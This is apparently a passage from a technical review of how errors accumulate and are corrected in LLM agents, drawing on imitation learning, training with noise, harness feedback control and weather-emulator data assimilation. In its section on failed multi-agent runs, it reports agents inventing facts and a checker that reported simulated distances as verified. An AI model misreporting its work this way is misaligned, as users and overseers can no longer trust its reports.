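Its theoretical spectrum is proportional to 1/(1.81 − 1.8·cos 2πf). Fitting a straight line to this spectrum on logarithmic axes, over the frequencies that a 64-step run can resolve, gives an exponent of about 1.6. Yet the system is damped, and an error halves in about seven steps. The two-state agent with a factor of 0.89 has a spectrum of almost the same shape. An exponent of 1.52 in runs this short is therefore good evidence that errors persist for several steps, but it does not distinguish slow damping from long memory. The exponent is also not an amplification factor, so a value above 1 does not indicate growth.

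### Equations with an unmeasured factor

Other papers start from the equations of numerical stability and apply them to language models. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, represent each step of a model's reasoning as a vector. If δ is the distance from an ideal line of reasoning, ξ is random noise and J is a Jacobian, then

δ(t+1) ≈ (I + J)·δ(t) + ξ(t)

This is the recursion used for integrated emulators. Let ρ be the spectral radius of I + J and σ² the variance of the noise. Starting from a correct state, the total variance after N steps is about

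σ²(ρ²ᴺ − 1)/(ρ² − 1)

Li and colleagues suppose that reasoning breaks down when this total variance passes a limit Ψ, which gives a maximum useful length. That length depends almost entirely on ρ. If Ψ is 100 times σ², reasoning would fail after about 16 steps with ρ = 1.105 and after 100 with ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.99, the total variance would level off at about half the limit, and reasoning would never fail for this reason.

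They assume a bound on the spectral radius of J instead of measuring ρ, and state that ρ is typically above 1 in complex tasks. They consider that finding the eigenvalues would take too much computation, so they replace the growth rate with a formula based on attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. To set the formula's two constants, they marked by hand the step where the reasoning first went wrong in each of 100 mathematics problems, labelled all earlier steps stable and all later ones unstable, and fitted the formula to those labels.

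The result may be useful for detecting bad reasoning, but a positive value means only that the text resembles text written after a mistake. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between its accumulated score and the distance from the hidden states (the vectors inside a model) of an ideal run by GPT-4o. That distance is hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's hidden states and two different models do not share a coordinate system.

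The reported scores raise further doubts. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scores 12.5 percent on the Omni-MATH benchmark in the main results, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scores 42.5 percent in another table. The small difference in version is unlikely to explain such a gap.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, calculated a factor for error growth and compared it with actual rollouts. A graph world model is a network that predicts how a set of connected items will change, such as tools that depend on each other's results. The factor is the spectral radius of the table of connections multiplied by the size of the network's weights. It was 8.7 for a simple chain of 50 items and 224.9 when every item was connected to every other.

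A factor of 8.7 would allow an error to grow about 10³⁰-fold in 32 steps, but in the rollouts, errors on the chain shrank slightly between steps 4 and 32. None of the three fully connected runs diverged, despite their very large factor. All three runs diverged on a graph with a few heavily connected hubs, although that graph's factor was only 24.3. The calculation gives an upper bound that is too loose here to identify the unstable cases. One reason may be that the paper's example network rescales the connections so that their spectral radius is 1 for any graph, whereas the formula uses the original value. The graphs were also simulated, with no language agent running on them.

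The paper's treatment of coupling is more useful. Suppose two parts of a state each keep 80 percent of their own error at every step and add 30 percent of it to the other part's error. Each error would fade on its own, but the coupled system's largest eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the total error grows. An agent's notes and code could interact this way if a wrong note leads to wrong code that then seems to confirm the note. A test that disturbed only one and reset the other would miss the growth.

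### Rounding errors inside the model

Software can compute a language model's Jacobian because the model turns its input tokens into vectors before processing them. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to those vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and measured the change in the final hidden state. They found three regimes. Changes below a certain size, which depends on the input, have no effect because rounding removes them. Slightly larger changes set off rounding errors that grow through the layers, almost regardless of the direction of the original change. Even larger changes have roughly the effect that the Jacobian predicts.

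In the middle regime, the output change could be more than a million times the input change. This ratio measures growth across the layers of one pass through the network, not growth from one agent step to the next. Between steps, the model has to choose a token. If the leading token is well ahead, a tiny change doesn't affect the choice and the next step receives identical text, so the error growth factor between steps is 0 for an agent that carries only text forward. If two tokens are nearly tied, the same change can switch the choice and change the course of the run.

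Islam and colleagues constructed such ties and tested a fine grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸. The winning token differed in about 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring grid points. Higher numerical precision moved the boundaries between regimes but did not remove them. Rounding may therefore explain why two runs of an agent with the same settings diverge, but the divergence does not mean that either run has made a mistake.

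Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed the effect over longer stretches of text. They slightly changed the vectors of a prompt, let the model reason from each version, and compared the hidden states as the texts grew. The runs separated in sudden jumps and then stayed within limits. They call this chaos, but we would also expect jumps if nothing visible happens until a token changes. A Lyapunov exponent describes a small difference that grows steadily, so it is unclear what an average over long pauses and sudden jumps would mean.

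Jaca and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no standard distance between hidden states or meanings, so they use several and report consistent results. That consistency makes the separation more credible, but the separation is not necessarily error, since two differently worded solutions can both be right.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that models in long conversations settle at a limited distance from their goal instead of drifting ever further. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrites a passage under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while new messages ask for conflicting changes. At each of eight turns, the researchers measure D, the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. D is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

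They then fit a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

This is the single-factor recursion with an amplification factor of 1 + b, and it levels off at −a/b if the factor is between −1 and 1.

| Llama 3.1 model | Slope b | Factor 1 + b | Estimated final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| 70B with reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| 8B | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
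| 8B with reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a force that pulls the model back, but pure chance would also produce them. If D were an independent random number at each turn, a lower value would usually follow a high one. The expected slope would be exactly −1, and the line would explain half of the variation in the changes. For the 70B model without reminders, the slope is −1.049 and the line explains 49.4 percent. A slope this close to −1 corresponds to a factor near 0, which means that this turn's difference is almost no help in predicting the next one.

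The last row shows that eight turns can establish little. A factor of −1.44 would produce ever larger swings, so the model would never settle at the estimated level of 17.6. Reminders of the goal reduced the average difference by 6 to 12 percent in simulated customer conversations, but in the rewriting task the estimated final level for the 70B model went up.

Using D as a measure of drift has a more basic problem. At every turn, GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation history as the model under test, including that model's earlier mistakes. D therefore compares single steps from the same state, so it is a kind of one-step error. If an early mistake leads the whole conversation in the wrong direction, GPT-4.1 may continue from it in much the same way, so D can stay low while the accumulated error is large.

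## Training agents to act well after mistakes

Developers can train agents on the situations that follow a mistake, even if they haven't measured an amplification factor. The usual training leaves these situations out, because an agent that learns by copying an expert's recorded runs only sees states that the expert reached. If the agent edits the wrong file early in a task, its later states may be unlike anything in its training data, because the expert would not have edited that file. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and it also affects emulators.

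Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured covariate shift in two coding agents that had learned from recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the agents and Claude on ten tasks and converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content. The distance between the agents' histories and Claude's fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. Claude's own runs stayed close to each other. Two histories can differ without either being wrong, so the distance is evidence of covariate shift but does not count mistakes.

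### The cost of copying an expert

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of covariate shift can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps. Adding up the T places where it could happen gives an average of at most

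T·ε·T = εT²

mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derived a better bound for a learner whose error rate is ε in the states that it reaches itself:

uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run by the learner and replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, working backwards from the last step. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most uε, so all T replacements change it by at most uTε.

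The proof of the Lax theorem adds up one-step errors in a similar way. It needs a stable solver because the solver carries each error to the end of the run. Here the expert takes over that role, so it has to be able to recover from mistakes. If the expert's actions multiply the remaining damage by a factor a < 1 at every step, the damage from one mistake adds up to u = 1/(1 − a), as in the damped regime, which is 10 when a = 0.9. If the expert can't repair anything, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

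The table uses ε = 0.001. Its middle column assumes the worst case, in which a learner trained to copy the expert gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

| Steps | Average mistakes after copying, worst case | Bound for training on own states, u = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 10 |

The total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps even if individual errors don't grow. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, a sequence of yes-or-no values in which a wrong value persists until another error reverses it. The formula for this example gives 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps at the same error rate. This is the neutral regime, where the chance of being wrong at a given step rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps taken, so the total number of wrong steps rises roughly with the square of that number.

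The table also overstates the second method's advantage, because ε is measured on different states in the two columns. The states a learner reaches are more varied than the expert's and probably harder. If the learner's error rate on those states were 0.005, the bound at 100 steps would be 5, and the advantage would be gone.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train the learner on the states it reaches itself. It first trains the learner on the expert's runs. Then the learner acts, and the expert records what it would have done in each state the learner reached. DAgger adds these states and actions to the data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the learners trained in these rounds has an error rate in its own states close to the best that any single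 learner could have achieved on the collected data.

### When copying is enough

Later results are more favorable to copying an expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accept that a given ε can lead to a performance gap of εT², but they ask how many expert runs the learner needs. They show that, for a given number of runs, the gap grows only linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner uses one network for all steps and can represent the expert exactly, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. Methods like DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, the copy did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

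Language agents often violate these assumptions. A model with 7 billion parameters can't reproduce a much larger one exactly, and most models choose their tokens partly at random. Foster and colleagues prove that growth with T² is unavoidable in general for experts whose actions are partly random, although growth may be linear if the expert can recover from mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that sees only a corrupted version of the expert's behaviour. Copying can then require exponentially more data as the task gets longer, but training on the learner's own states avoids this.

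*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves that no guarantee for long tasks, whatever their length, can depend on single-step error alone. Its counterexample is a learner that gets every step right except the last, which it never repairs. If training weighted 100 steps equally, this learner's average error would be 1 percent, but it would fail on every run rather than on the 63 percent that pᵗ implies.

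### Matching the methods

Each way of training an emulator for long rollouts has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Emulator method | Closest agent method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | Faulty tools and unclear instructions | The disturbance usually changes what the agent reads and leaves its work untouched |
| Diverted chain, in which a solver labels the network's own states | DAgger, in which an expert labels the agent's own states | The expert is usually another model and can be wrong |
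| Unrolled training | Reinforcement learning on the agent's own runs | The agent gets a score, with no derivatives linking it to each step |
| Denoising | Recovery demonstrations | Nobody can measure how far a failed attempt is from a correct one |

The second match is the closest. Both methods let the learner choose the states and then get the right next step for those states from a more reliable source, so neither penalises the learner for earlier mistakes. The first match is looser than it looks. The derivation for emulators, in which noise acts as a penalty on the Jacobian, requires small changes to a numerical state, and a failed tool call is not that kind of change.

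### Experts that advise or take over

Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger so that the expert finishes the task. A student model starts to fix a software bug, and a stronger model, the expert, takes over at a random turn no later than the thirtieth. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier steps. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's steps.

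On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, training with these corrections beat training on expert runs alone by a relative 14 percent for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student solved 39.0 percent of the issues after training on 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs, 23 more issues than after training on about 2,000 full expert runs. With more expert runs added to the training data, it solved 40.0 percent.

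The choice of training data mattered as much as the method. Some runs passed the tests even though the student had got stuck, for example by repeating an identical command three times or reading files 20 times in a row. These runs made up only 8.5 percent of the smaller student's data, but with them included it scored 11 percent on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of issues. It scored 17 percent without them and 13.3 percent before any of this training. Almost all of the larger student's gain also disappeared when it was trained on its own part of each run as well as the expert's. Training on an agent's own runs therefore helps only if something separates the good steps from the bad ones, which a passed test at the end doesn't do.

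Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act, and the teacher's chance of being picked falls to zero during training. The student trains on the action the teacher would take at each turn, even when the student is the one acting. In a second version, the student starts each task and the teacher finishes it, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method.

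They compared both with three alternatives. The first was copying the teacher's successful runs. The second was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and the teacher scores each of the student's tokens. The third was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that runs an agent several times on one task and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. The table shows the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 34 that failed to build.

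| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat the best of the three alternatives by 3.9 and 3.6 points. Its lead over on-policy distillation was larger early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20 of 100 test issues with DAgger and 13 with distillation. Li and colleagues argue that this is because a weak student acting alone soon reaches states so bad that the teacher's advice is of little use. The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that student trained on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the others.

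### Noisy tools and unclear instructions

Agents that do well in clean tests often do worse when tools fail or users communicate badly. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added such problems to existing tests while keeping every task solvable. On τ²-bench, where agents serve customers, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with difficult users and to 0.61 with unreliable tools.

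*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) adds similar problems to training. Its method, NoisyAgent, makes some users vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and some tool results wrong, cut short or missing. It uses reinforcement learning with 64 runs per task, at most half of them noisy, and compares noisy runs only with other noisy runs. Training starts without noise. NoisyAgent makes the noise more frequent and more severe whenever the success rate in noisy runs comes within 5 percentage points of the rate in clean runs.

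The results let us separate general ability from resistance to noise. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's average scores over six kinds of task, including airline bookings and food delivery. NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Clean score | Noisy score | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 77% |
| GSPO | 28.6 | 22.1 | 77% |
| NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 86% |

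Ordinary reinforcement learning raised both scores by about half but left the share unchanged. Training with noise raised the share by nine points. Results were nearly the same for a 32-billion-parameter model, which kept 75 percent before either kind of training, 76 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 85 percent after training with noise. The test somewhat favours NoisyAgent, because some of the same researchers built the benchmark and its kinds of noise largely match those used in training.

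The noise schedule also mattered. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.0 without training noise, 21.5 with the full method and only 13.3 when every training run was noisy. Too much noise harms emulators by pulling their predictions towards the average. It probably harms the agent for a different reason. When nearly every run of a task fails, the scores hardly differ, so the agent learns little from comparing the runs.

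NoisyAgent trains an agent to cope with bad information from outside. An agent's own mistakes are different because they leave behind wrong files and false conclusions, often with no error message.

### Learning to recover from failure

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training agents on recoveries from failed attempts. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, attempts command-line tasks, and the software saves a snapshot of the machine at the end of each failed attempt. A stronger model then continues from the snapshot. It is told that the attempt failed but not why, so it has to inspect the damage, find the cause and complete the task. Filtering left about 10,000 successful recoveries, and the smaller model trained on about 6,000 of them.

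A second phase uses reinforcement learning. When the model fails a task, the software saves the failed state and later starts 16 new attempts from it, which can be compared with one another. To see why this helps, suppose a certain failed state comes up in one run out of 16 and the model repairs it one time in ten. Ordinary training would produce a repair about once in 160 runs, while 16 attempts from the saved state would include at least one repair 81 percent of the time.

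On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model solved 20.2 percent of tasks before training and 25.8 percent after training on the demonstrations. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 28.0 percent, and the recovery version raised it to 34.8 percent. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gap between the two GRPO versions is about six tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the final model solved 58.4 percent, up from 45.2 percent. Larger models do much better, and Xie and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8 percent.

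Recovery demonstrations resemble denoising because both train a model to return from a damaged state. Thermalizer, which corrects drifting emulators, could only return the flow to a realistic state, not necessarily the correct one, whereas a recovery that passes the task's tests reaches a correct state. But Thermalizer also detects when a correction is needed. In ReTerm's recovery exercises, the model learns from the prompt that its previous attempt failed, while an agent at work has to notice this itself.

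An agent can also get better at recovering from failures without finishing more tasks. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on recorded runs to which they had added tool failures and repairs written by GPT-5. The agent also looks up similar failures in a list while it works. With the list, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model recovered from 89.7 percent of failures. Without it, the model recovered from 61.4 percent, still nearly double the 32.8 percent of an agent trained only on successful runs. Yet the agent without the list and the one trained only on successful runs completed almost the same share of tasks, 57.3 and 57.4 percent. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results, so these numbers may not carry over to real tools.

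### Noise inside the network

Another kind of training with noise disturbs the model itself. Companies often shrink a model before deploying it, either by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer digits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that this badly hurts agents' performance. When they removed 20 percent of the internal channels in part of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its success rate on the shopping test WebShop fell from 57.0 to 2.3 percent.

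The SPrPO method multiplies the signals in these channels by random factors near 1 during reinforcement learning, with less noise in the channels that affect the results most. After the same pruning, the model trained this way succeeded 12.4 percent of the time. With weights stored in six bits, the SPrPO model scored 55.7 percent and the ordinary model scored 45.2 percent. In both tests, equal noise in every channel gave worse results than no noise.

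SPrPO is useful, but it addresses a different problem from error growth. In the split of an emulator's error, noise changes v, the state that the network receives, while pruning changes N, the network itself. A network that multiplied every old error by 1.01, both before and after pruning, would be perfectly robust in SPrPO's sense, yet its errors would grow without limit. A strongly damped network could become much less accurate after pruning and still recover from each new mistake.

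### Fewer mistakes or better recovery

As with METR's time horizons, these higher scores could come from fewer new mistakes or from better recovery. Li and colleagues' smaller student scored 22.9 percent with copying and 27.3 percent with DAgger. If success followed pᵗ and the student never repaired a mistake, an error rate only 12 percent lower would explain the whole gain.

Li and colleagues also measured how far this student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student had reached. With copying, the average difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10 and ended about 20 percent lower than with copying. This is good evidence that DAgger reduces covariate shift. But the measure, like Dongre and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4.1, covers only new one-step errors, the ε in the second bound.

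The ReTerm study also comes closer to measuring recovery. Another language model read the Terminal-Bench runs, with human checks, and judged whether the agent had recovered from each of five kinds of error. Recovery rates were higher with recovery training than with ordinary GRPO for every kind, but only the rate for tool-use errors exceeded 32 percent. This roughly corresponds to a higher recovery rate in the two-state model, where an agent can leave and regain the right track. The comparison is imperfect because each agent made its own errors, and one agent's errors may have been easier to recover from. The full method also raised the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition, which involved no tools or files, from 73.3 to 93.3 percent, so part of the gain in recovery probably reflects better general ability.

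A fairer test would start every agent from the same saved failures, excluding any used in training, and compare how many each agent repairs. ReTerm's snapshots would make this easy. To see whether errors grow, researchers would also have to count how many later steps each unrepaired mistake spoils.

Ordinary reinforcement learning should have some of the same effect, since the agent trains on its own states and earns the reward if it repairs its mistakes in time. The thinking models that resisted self-conditioning had trained this way, though the harness also deleted their earlier reasoning. In the experiments here, ordinary reinforcement learning did not change the share of the score that agents kept under noise, and it produced lower recovery rates than training from saved failures. But these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. The leading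 laboratories train much larger models on far more tasks, and those models may have repaired so many of their own failures that special recovery training would add little.

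## Correcting an agent while it runs

Even the best-trained agents make mistakes, so developers also try to correct those mistakes during the run. Weather forecasters have long done this with their models through data assimilation. Every few hours, they compare the latest forecast with new observations, move the model's state partway towards the observations, and start the next forecast from there. ECMWF's physics-based system produces the starting state for AIFS this way.

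### Pulling a forecast back towards the observations

Suppose the state is a single number. The forecast is x, the observation is y, and the correction has strength K, between 0 and 1:

corrected state = x + K·(y − x)

With K = 0 the observation has no effect, and with K = 1 it replaces the forecast. If the observation has an error η of its own, the recursion for the accumulated error becomes

e(n+1) = (1 − K)·(a·e(n) + ε) + K·η

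The correction turns the amplification factor a into (1 − K)a. With a = 1.1 and K = 0.2, the factor is 0.88, so an unstable model becomes a damped one. If ε = 0.001 and the observations are perfect, the error levels off below 0.007. Without corrections, it would reach about 138 after 100 steps.

If corrections come only every m steps, an existing error grows by a factor of aᵐ between them, so stability requires (1 − K)aᵐ < 1. The table shows how strong the corrections must be when a = 1.1.

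| Steps between corrections | K must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.85 |

Stronger corrections have a cost, because they also copy more of the observation's own error into the state.

Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2024), in *Data Assimilation with Machine Learning Surrogate Models*, tested this on the first version of FourCastNet, which began to blow up after ten days in the two-year benchmark. Every six hours throughout 2023, they corrected its state with slightly noisy values from ERA5. When the observed points were 500 kilometres apart, the error stayed level all year, even though they covered only 0.31 percent of the state. At 556 kilometres, the run failed after about 150 days, when wind speeds near a typhoon grew faster than the observations could correct them.

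They also proved a theorem that explains the success. It replaces (1 − K)a with the matrix (I − KH)J, where H picks out the observed variables and J is the Jacobian of the true weather. If this matrix always multiplies the size of an error by at most some λ < 1, the error eventually stays below a fixed multiple of (γ + ε)/(1 − λ), where γ is the size of the observation noise, so the emulator only has to be accurate from one correction to the next. *Long-Time Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters for Chaotic and Machine-Learned Dynamical Systems* (2024) proves a similar result for another common method of assimilation.

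Real observations are harder to use. Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024), in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, corrected several emulators with measurements of surface pressure alone. They ran 80 parallel forecasts and used the differences between them to estimate wind, temperature and humidity from the pressure readings. All three pure emulators became unstable within four weeks, including SFNO and Pangu-Weather, whose surface temperatures never blew up in the two-year benchmark without corrections. The corrections contained small-scale noise, which built up from one cycle to the next.

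Smoothing the corrections kept GraphCast stable, and it matched the pressure observations about as well as a physics-based model did. But its errors in the height of the 500 hPa surface were nearly three times as large. A state can therefore agree with all the measurements and still be badly wrong elsewhere, much as a program can pass all its tests and fail on a case they don't cover.

### The harness as a feedback controller

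For an agent, the observations are test results, other tool outputs and any state that the harness has stored. The harness determines how often they reach the model and how forcefully, from a one-line warning to a return to a saved state. But the harness alone does not determine K, because the effect of a correction also depends on how the model responds to it. In the ledger experiment, a reminder before every message acted like K = 1, while a single reminder often failed to restore the count for long.

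Zhang and colleagues describe the harness as a feedback controller, the part of a control system that compares results with a goal and adjusts what happens next. They treat recovery from errors as a property of the harness, not of the model. They also define control lag as the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a correction reaching the model.

One experiment tested how much the harness matters by running three models with three harnesses on 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one added checks at every step, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to earlier states. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

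| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends heavily on what they compared, since they chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that differed in many ways. The full harness beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points with every model, which is a more useful result. The researchers did not measure control lag or stability in these runs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from damping errors and how much from making fewer of them.

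Control lag matters in theory because a late correction can make a system unstable. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that reasoning and tool use both add delay to a feedback loop. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, works out the consequences for a group of agents that exchange claims while a verifier pulls them back towards the truth. The problem reduces to separate equations of the form

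e(n+1) = a·e(n) − β·e(n−δ)

where β is the strength of the correction and δ is its delay. Take a = 1, β = 1 and a delay of two steps, and suppose the error has been 10 for some time. The next values are 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40. The first correction removes the error completely, but the verifier is still responding to old values, so it keeps subtracting 10.

When a is just below 1, the correction strength must be below 1 for a delay of one step, 0.62 for two, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten. A verifier that responds slowly should therefore correct gently. This is consistent with the rule that infrequent observations call for stronger correction, because that rule applies when the correction is based on the current error, not an old one.

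There is little evidence that language models behave this way. Itkin had six models estimate numbers while external software calculated the corrections, and in five of them the errors varied more when the delay was longer. A larger study with 400 factual questions was inconclusive about whether delay made errors more or less variable, largely because the models often declined to answer.

*RAudit* (2026) applies a standard industrial controller to a language model's reasoning but describes this as an approximation, because agents are not linear time-invariant systems. In a linear time-invariant system, the same correction always has the same effect, and doubling the correction doubles its effect, but a harness message has no such fixed effect. Treating a harness as a controller helps in deciding what to measure, such as how often corrections come and how late, but the stability thresholds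 can't yet be used to set up a harness.

### How often agents repair their own mistakes

Agents repair many of their errors unaided, so the harness doesn't need to correct every one. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop applications in *When to Intervene?* Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52 percent. The rate was 55 percent on desktop tasks and 33 percent on web tasks.

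Agents never repaired almost half of the errors. When they did recover, the median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78. Some runs may have ended before the agent could recover, but this pattern suggests that agents fix some errors almost at once and hardly ever fix others. If every error had the same chance of repair at each step, a median of two steps would imply a chance of about 0.3, and fewer than 3 percent of errors would remain after ten steps.

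The study also helps explain why newer agents complete longer tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 1.9 errors per run and repaired 46 percent of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 and repaired 66 percent. Fewer errors and better recovery together cut the average number of unrepaired errors per run by about two thirds. METR's success rates could not separate these two causes.

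In the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task 60.0 percent of the time when they repaired every error, 20.6 percent when they repaired none, and 18.0 percent when they repaired only some. A single unrepaired error may be enough to make a task fail, which would explain why partial recovery looks no better than none. But these results are observational. Easy tasks probably lead to both more recoveries and more completions, and a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so it may come from a harder task.

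For the same reason, we should be cautious about the finding that agents learn from repairing errors. After repairing one error, they repaired 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 percent of later errors of other types. Some types are easier to repair, which would raise the first figure even if the agents learned nothing.

Duan and colleagues suggest that the harness should wait when the agent is likely to recover and intervene when it isn't. Their predictor of recovery was moderately accurate, but they did not test whether interventions based on it help.

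### Evidence that agents leave unused

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web research, back to the first unrepaired error that led to the failure. In two sets of runs that make up most of the sample, this error typically appeared 18 percent of the way through, and the failure became visible much later. The most common errors were poor decisions made with adequate information (42 percent) and invented facts or results (26 percent).

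In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and then continued as before. One checker noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. In terms of the correction rule, the observation was available, but K was close to zero.

The agents or their tools responded to a problem in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or plan. Usually the agent made a new plan that changed its next action, but it kept the belief that had caused the problem, so it returned to the same loop. The study would have left out most successful corrections, because it included only failed runs and traced each failure to an error that survived.

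Wang and colleagues also judged which kinds of check could have caught each error. A check can count more than once in a run.

| Check | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| Fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the environment | 43% |
| Rule that stops runs making no progress | 40% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
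| Tests | 21% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. These are judgments by a language model, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. The model placed the first error within one step of a human label in 59 percent of the runs that could be compared, but the two labels are based on different definitions of the decisive error.

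The harness can also cause errors. A simple text search found that a content filter had stopped the main agent in 26 of 58 runs from one part of the data. In 25 of them, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

### A million steps by voting

The most striking success with run-time correction is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

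They gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking mode. Each call received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Earlier mistakes therefore couldn't fill up the context, and the sliding windows in the running-sum task had the same advantage. The software sampled answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead of any other.

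To see how well this works, suppose each vote is correct with probability p and that all wrong votes agree on one alternative. Any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins has exactly k more correct votes than wrong ones. Swapping correct and wrong votes gives a matching sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The same ratio applies to every such pair, so the correct answer wins with probability

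1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision falls from one in 100 to about one in 970,000. Raising the formula to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance that the whole solution contains no error.

| Required lead k | Success with p = 0.99 | Success with p = 0.999 |
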